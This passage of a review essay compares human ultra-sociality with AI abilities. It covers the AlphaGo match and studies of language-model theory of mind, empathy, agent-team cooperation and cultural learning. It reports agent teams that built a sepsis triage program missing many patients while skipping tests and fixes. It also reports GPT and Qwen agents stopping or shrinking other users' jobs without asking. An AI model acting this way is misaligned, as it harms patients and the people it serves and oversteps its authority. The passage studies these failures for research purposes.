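Lee then asked what would still define a human being beside a machine that could think for itself, and answered that the physical body would. This is similar to Kim's answer, with the body in place of feeling. Lee saw that this distinction might not last long either, because people who met only online during the pandemic could not be sure there was a body at the other end.

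These columns all treat the match as a contest over what humans have left. Kim Ji-yeon (2017), in *AlphaGo Case Study*, focused more on how the audience behaved. The study treats the match as an extended version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. AlphaGo was the machine, Lee Sedol was the human witness, and the spectators were the interrogators.

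Kim Ji-yeon borrows the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that such a test really separates members of a society from outsiders. Collins compares it to questioning a spy who claims to come from a certain town. A longtime resident can ask about things that no book contains.

AlphaGo did not pass as human, since it made both brilliant and terrible moves that no professional would make. But over the few days of the match, spectators began to treat it like a person. They called it "Al-sabeom", using a title for Go instructors. During the third game, two commentators exclaimed that it had taught them yet another lesson. South Korea's Go association gave it an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank.

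People also changed how they talked about themselves. Commentators began to say that a move looked good "to human eyes", and Lee Sedol spoke of what "humans" could still manage. Kim Ji-yeon thinks the spectators had moved to a new viewpoint from which they looked down on both humans and AI. The study concludes that humans and AI need not be competitors, since AlphaGo played well without understanding Go as people do.

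Social identity theory can explain the same remarks more simply. People describe themselves as members of a group when they are aware of another group, just as a Korean travelling abroad becomes more conscious of being Korean. The study's evidence, a selection of remarks by commentators and players, fits both explanations. It is better evidence that people will treat a machine as a social partner, which Jang's group had only wondered about. Learning from others is part of ultra-sociality, and professional players were learning from a program that had no awareness of teaching them.

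In *When a robot becomes one of us*, the Korean columnist Lim (2025) describes an audience laughing, some nervously and some in awe, as a humanoid robot blinked and nodded through an interview. Lim has stopped looking for a quality that machines lack, and suggests that the real test may be whether people can remain humane among machines with human expressions.

### The experiments and the book

*Ultra Social*, published a year after humans lost at a game of reasoning, locates human uniqueness in sociality. Jang's own experiments would lead us to expect people to respond to such a defeat in a very similar way. The book could therefore be an example of the compensation Jang was measuring in other people. This is an inference from comparing the book with the experiments, and none of the authors discussed above makes it.

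Jang has a good reply. The case for ultra-sociality rests on comparisons with apes, and most of it is older than AlphaGo. Herrmann's tests date from 2007, when computers were still weak Go players, and Campbell used the term in 1983. Jang's own interest probably predates the match too. In his research statement, he describes ten years of work on topics that include sociality, and mentions the *Computers in Human Behavior* study as recently published. Even if the match did influence his choice of subject, that wouldn't show that his thesis is false.

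The reply defends the claim that humans differ from apes, but it does not extend to machines, because what makes humans distinctive depends on the comparison. Monin makes a similar point in Simmons's article, saying that when people compared themselves with animals, they named language, reason and logic as the defining human traits. All three still separate humans from chimpanzees, but the Stanford list of attributes shared with AI now includes language and logic.

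The same could happen to parts of ultra-sociality. Chimpanzees rarely copied the solution to a puzzle in Herrmann's experiment, but that result doesn't show what a computer program can copy. Conversely, a quality that separates humans from machines may be one that humans share with apes, since a chimpanzee has a body, feels fear and forms attachments to its companions. To show that sociality sets humans apart from both, Jang would also need to compare humans with machines, ability by ability.

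## How AI systems perform on the abilities that make humans ultra-social

Researchers have tested AI systems on four abilities that contribute to ultra-sociality: working out what others believe, responding to their feelings, cooperating in groups and learning from one another. Most of the systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models in these studies all have successors, so the results, especially the failures, may be out of date.

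### Working out what others believe

The standard test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The tester asks a child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who only keeps track of the marble will say the box. To give the right answer, the basket, the child has to distinguish Sally's outdated belief from the marble's actual location.

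Michal Kosinski found in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many stories of this kind as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Small changes to a story could still make earlier models fail. In another classic story, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original but failed this version.

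Melanie Sclar and colleagues then generated stories designed to trip models up. GPT-4o got 9% of them right and Llama-3.1-70B got none, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). These worst-case scores don't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary stories.

Newer models handle altered wording better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The alterations consistently misled the reasoning models, including GPT-5, less than other models. The researchers think reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and doubt that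 they reason about minds in a new way.

Sahin and colleagues studied how two smaller open models solve the Sally story. They tested individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They gave the model a story in which a character does not see the object being moved, copied one head's output, and inserted it while the model processed a story in which she does see the move. If the model's answer changed, that head helped produce it.

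One set of attention heads detects whether a belief is out of date, and a later set retrieves the answer. The first set also detects when a photograph no longer matches the scene it shows, and when a copied list in a computer program no longer matches the original. When the researchers added the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories, the answers changed about as much as they did with the signal from the belief stories.

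Humans seem to differ from the models, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But a general method can still work well, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs.

All these tests use questions about a character in a story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that can say what someone believes will not always act on it. Games are one way to check whether it does. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had 67 people and several models play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. The employer, who chose each round whether to inspect, was a program that adapted to the player, so the player had to anticipate its next move and how it would react.

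People averaged 0.545 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1, an older model, averaged only 0.371, but it reached 0.556 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing. The older model could therefore do the task, but it needed to be told how.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored above the human average against opponents at all three levels of sophistication. It did better as the opponents got more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans because they had three or four seconds to make each choice, while the models had no deadline and got the earlier moves in the prompt.

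A live conversation is harder because a player has to find out what the other side knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a persuasion game. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target initially prefers C and would prefer B if it knew everything. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not the rest, so the persuader has to know which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

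In the first experiment, humans and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions truthfully. o3 excelled when the researchers showed it what information and preferences the program had, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Humans did moderately well in both conditions.

When the researchers replaced the program with people, o3 was the better persuader, significantly so when it had the information about its target. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade by rhetoric, without planning around what the other person thinks. Success with people is therefore not a reliable measure of theory of mind, since people can be influenced in other ways.

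A better score on story tests does not guarantee a better conversation either. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model with four techniques that raise such scores. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with maths, coding or editing. Some helped in counselling conversations, but the gains were often too small to notice when 100 people compared the replies.

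### Responding to feelings

Tests of AI empathy mostly measure how empathetic a reply seems. They cannot show emotional empathy, which requires feeling. A comforting reply does suggest some understanding of the other person's situation, so the tests measure cognitive empathy, but only indirectly.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, in which outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones. This held even when trained crisis responders had written the human replies, and when readers knew which replies came from AI.

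Those participants were judging replies to someone else. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied whether people would choose a human's or an AI's empathy for themselves. Participants read about a distressing situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he has died, and imagined themselves in it. They then chose between two decks of replies, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and rated the reply they received on a seven-point scale.

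| Study | Participants | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | 20 imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | 20 imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | 16 imagined, half of them happy | Crisis responders and others picked for good replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
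| 4 | 148 adults online | 6 from their own lives | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Participants rated the replies for overall quality in Study 1 and for empathy in the other studies. In every study, people chose humans more often but rated the AI replies higher, a pattern the researchers call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was mild, and about a quarter of participants in Studies 1 and 4 chose AI most of the time.

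AI's lead in the ratings was large against student assistants and small against carefully chosen writers, so it depends heavily on which humans AI is compared with. Participants also rated only replies from the source they had chosen. If they picked AI for situations where they expected it to do well, its ratings would be higher than under random assignment.

Strangers wrote all the human replies, and no conversation followed. Most people would take their troubles to a friend or partner, and ultra-sociality includes the ability to form such bonds. Even compared with strangers' high-quality replies, AI replies had no reliable advantage in making people feel connected to the writer or in seeming authentic.

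### Cooperating in groups

Engineers increasingly set up teams of AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out long tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. A team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of a program.

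In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 costs $108,000 and discharging the other 73 costs $36,500, an average of $1,445 per patient.

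Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for two weaker models. But the gap did not always grow with capability. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

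The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term since the 1960s for people's tendency to leave an emergency to other bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The same three behaviours explained the news gap much less well.

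Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

Those agents shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent worked for a different person, and all of them drew on a shared, limited resource. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes and group bookings. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone.

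In the computing scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did.

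Some of the failures had mundane causes. In the group bookings, one person made a special request, which was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the order. But that agent had the request in view only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they only reran them.

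At the clinic, the agents tended to offer urgent patients a later date or other advice instead of moving a routine appointment. With firmer instructions, Opus 5 teams got 95.3% of cases right, up from 70.5% and above the coordinator's 84.3%.

Neither study included teams of people, so the results don't show that AI agents cooperate less well than humans. A human committee would probably also do worse than one well-informed person with authority over everything. The results do show that agents can be very capable individually and still need someone to design the institutions they work in, whereas human groups have generally had to invent their own.

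Yao, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare AI directly with people in *Human–AI social cooperation*, a Chinese-language review that draws mainly on economic games. It opens with humans' "ultra-social" (超社会) traits, citing Turchin and Gowdy. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. Humans keep about 70% of the money on average, whereas language models split it equally in 70% of trials and never kept all of it.

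In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People cooperate in about 37% of trials, and language models have cooperated more often.

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers could easily change how generous the models were by telling them to be selfish, which led them to maximize their own payoff, or to value fairness, which led them to share more. When asked to act as fair arbiters, the models tended to split things equally, whereas human arbiters considered what each person had contributed.

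### Learning from one another

Training on human writing lets a language model copy what people know, but cumulative culture also requires learners to improve what they receive and pass it on.

Language-model agents can develop shared conventions. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name for something. The whole population settled on one name, although each agent had information only about its own encounters. A committed minority could later switch the group to a different name, as can happen with human conventions.

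Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested learning over generations in 2024. Their agents took turns deciding how much to give to another agent, which received more than the giver lost. Givers could see how each recipient had treated others. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers received the survivors' strategies as advice before forming their own.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did significantly better than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. Only the Claude agents benefited from an option to punish others by giving up some of their own resources. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model. So some agents can pass on a cooperative norm and build on it, at least in a simple game where the experimenters decide who survives and who learns from whom. Inventing better tools or methods over many generations is a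 much harder test.

Copies of one model may also be too alike to learn well as a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents at a time chose which service to send a request to. They left capacity unused even after seeing a shared record of what had worked. With the same information, they tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste more than giving all nine the same number. People in a group naturally differ, which gives them more varied solutions to copy.

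### Ability and motive

A machine could "match" human sociality by performing as well as a person, or by having the motives behind it, such as needing company, caring about reputation and being hurt by exclusion. The studies above measure performance, and high performance is weak evidence of these motives.

With reputation, for example, Vallinder and Hughes's agents used information about how others had behaved, which is different from minding what others think. Whether exclusion hurts a language model would be even harder to test. A model left out of the ball-tossing game Cyberball might report feeling worse, as people do, whether or not the exclusion had hurt it, because its training text contains many descriptions of people being left out.

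The psychologist Daryl Cameron, one of Wenger's co-authors, makes a good case that performance can be enough. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), he objects to dismissing AI empathy just because the AI has no body and cannot feel. He thinks researchers should take people's experience seriously when they say a reply was valuable to them. AI is also widely available and does not get tired of listening. Wenger adds that it may be most useful when there is no human to turn to.

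The same reasoning applies to other abilities. De Haan and colleagues treat behaving as if one had theory of mind as equivalent to having it. Similarly, a patient at the clinic needs an appointment, regardless of the booking agent's motives.

Anat Perry holds the opposing view about empathy. As Wenger summarizes her argument, human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. People have limited emotional energy, so giving it to someone shows that the person matters. AI makes no such effort, so even a perfect reply from it cannot show this.

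The evidence on this is mixed. In Wenger's studies, participants tended to rate replies higher when they thought more effort had gone into them, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have been judging the AI replies as if a human had written them. People's preference for human replies fits Perry's view, but it could also come from a general distrust of algorithms, which also appears when people want advice.

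Motives also affect what happens when nobody has given instructions. Yao and colleagues trace human cooperation to evolution, emotion and culture, and a language model's to its design, training text and prompt. Someone who fears losing friends has a reason to keep a promise that no one is enforcing. An AI agent's makers have to train it to be that reliable, or its users have to ask it to be, and the game experiments show that a different prompt can remove that reliability.
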